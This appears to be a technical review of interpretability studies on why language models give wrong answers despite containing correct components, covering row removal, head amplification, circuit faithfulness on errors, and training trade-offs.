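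Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, searched instead for faulty components, namely rows of the MLP weight matrices whose removal corrects wrong solutions while leaving right ones intact. On ten sets of word problems, each built around a recurring error, removing less than 1% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%. As a control on four of the sets, they ran the same optimisation starting from random selections of the same size, and accuracy never exceeded 30%.

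This is a large effect for an intervention that only removes rows. However, four-fifths of the problems in each set were also used to choose the rows, and with about a million rows to choose from in each model, the selection can itself fit those problems. On reworded problems, removing the same rows raised accuracy by an average of 46 points in Llama-3.1-8B but only 15 in Qwen3-8B. For one type of error, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 2% to 93% on the original wording but only from 28% to 42% on the new wording.

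The researchers also fine-tuned rows they had found on a mixed set of errors. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, while LoRA reduced it to 50%. This is better evidence that selecting these rows helps with repair, but fine-tuning can also teach the model something new.

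Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used much less fitting in their study of negation, *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and checked whether the models preferred a correct answer to one that would be right without the negation. The models got 45–58% right, which is close to guessing. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference toward the correct answer on at least 95% of prompts. When the researchers blocked attention to earlier words in the later layers, accuracy rose to 64–69%. The later layers had therefore been overriding some correct processing, but about a third of the answers were still wrong, even with the best cutoff layer for each model.

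*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models counting the letters in a word often compute the right number and then suppress it in the last layers, and that going from two to nine billion parameters doesn't help. The evidence is mixed. Linear probes can recover the count, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Patching identified late components that suppress the right answer, but only on prompts where the model already favoured that answer. Overall accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some models almost always answered 1.

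### Too weak or not yet formed

A component can be outvoted because its signal is too weak or because it doesn't yet compute the right thing. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) separates these possibilities at a point in training when small models do worse than chance at choosing between two names. In a model with 160 million parameters, the right name trailed by 0.75, and multiplying an immature head's output by 16 only reduced this to 0.54. In a 410-million-parameter model, replacing the immature head with its version from later in training closed 68% of the gap to the mature model. Amplifying the immature heads could not help much because they had not yet learned their function.

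By this test, GPT-2 XL's heads for parentheses had already formed, since amplifying their output by a factor of two or less was enough. Amplifying heads barely improved the model's arithmetic, as one would expect if the relevant components were missing, although amplifying neurons instead might give a different result.

### A correct circuit or a better heuristic

Amplification works on any component that favours the right answer, whether it implements an algorithm or a good heuristic. A head that can tell one parenthesis from two but gets three and four wrong still counts as sound, although it implements only a partial rule.

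Even CodeLlama's best head may not be a correct circuit. The test prompts never close a parenthesis before the model has to answer, so a head that counted opening parentheses, or used the distance back to "print", would get them all right. It would fail on "print(str(454)", which has two opening parentheses but needs only one more closing one. The head mainly attends to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open, which fits either a proper count or a rule based on distance.

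An account of a model's behaviour should also predict its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) tested this on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes sentences such as "Kim and Rosa went to the park, and Kim gave a bone to" with the name that appears only once. Some of its attention heads copy names to the output, and others keep them from copying the repeated name. The circuit has a faithfulness score of 0.956. It gave the same answer as the model on more than 99% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15% of those the model got wrong. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the right answer. Across this circuit and three found automatically, agreement with the model was 97.3–99.5% on right answers and 11.4–41.7% on errors.

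The researchers then restored some of the omitted attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on the model's 225 errors rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on the errors to at most 41%. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name raised it to 20%, so the restored heads did more than make errors more common.

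Most of the recovered errors came from the existing name-copying heads, not from a separate faulty mechanism that promoted the wrong name. The restored heads changed the signals that these heads received, which led them to copy the wrong name. Passing on just one of the altered signals reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. In 107 cases, replacing information about the object, such as the bone, with information about a snack restored the right answer.

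This complicates the idea that sound components compete with faulty ones, because the same head can be sound on one prompt and faulty on another. Rai and colleagues measured which components favour the right token, but did not test whether the others predict which wrong token a model chooses. The faithfulness score for Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit is similarly limited because it covers only correct answers. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing a model's errors necessary but not sufficient for explaining the model.

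### Why the competitors remain

If the correct circuit is outvoted, the model might still be in the cleanup phase, like the small networks that had built their algorithm but not yet removed what they had memorised. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found a similar competition on sparse parity. A few neurons, whose weights grew quickly, formed a small subnetwork that took over the predictions, while the other neurons slowly decayed. If this is happening in language models, the competing circuits should shrink with further training, and removing them should do little harm.

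*The Heuristic Core* (2024) looked for this kind of competition in a pretrained language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It compared subnetworks that partly generalised with smaller ones that did not. The two groups used largely the same attention heads, whereas competing subnetworks should have used different ones. No small subnetwork generalised as well as the full model. In this case, generalisation seems to build on the heuristics instead of replacing them, so removing the heuristics would also damage generalisation.

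If undertraining is the cause, more examples of the task should shift the balance towards the sound components, as they may have done in CodeLlama. A larger network should have less interference between tasks if model size is the cause. GPT-2 XL's failure on three parentheses is evidence against a simple version of the model size explanation, although few of its heads needed amplifying.

For parentheses, the results make it unlikely that training is stuck on the task itself. Multiplying a head's output is equivalent to scaling its output weights. If the contributions add up as in the formula, gradually scaling up those weights increases the right token's lead and so lowers the loss on this task, but it could still increase the loss on other text.

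That possibility is central to the view that heuristics suit the network better. A component that interferes with one task may be useful for many others. *Copy Suppression* (2023), for instance, describes heads in GPT-2 Small whose main effect on ordinary text is to lower the model's confidence in particular tokens. Such a head looks faulty whenever the suppressed token is the right answer. Researchers still don't know why models form these heads.

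There is some evidence of such trade-offs. When Akhtar and colleagues amplified arithmetic neurons, performance on poetry fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Rai and colleagues tested their repaired models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 20 amplified heads, Llama2-7b solved nine more problems, Pythia-6.9B one more and CodeLlama-7b one fewer. With up to 60 amplified heads, the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia fell by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

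Small changes on 164 problems are little guide to the loss on ordinary text. If amplifying the sound heads lowers that loss, further training should favour the same change. If it raises the loss, training on the same text should tend to keep the competitors, even when the model already contains a better answer.
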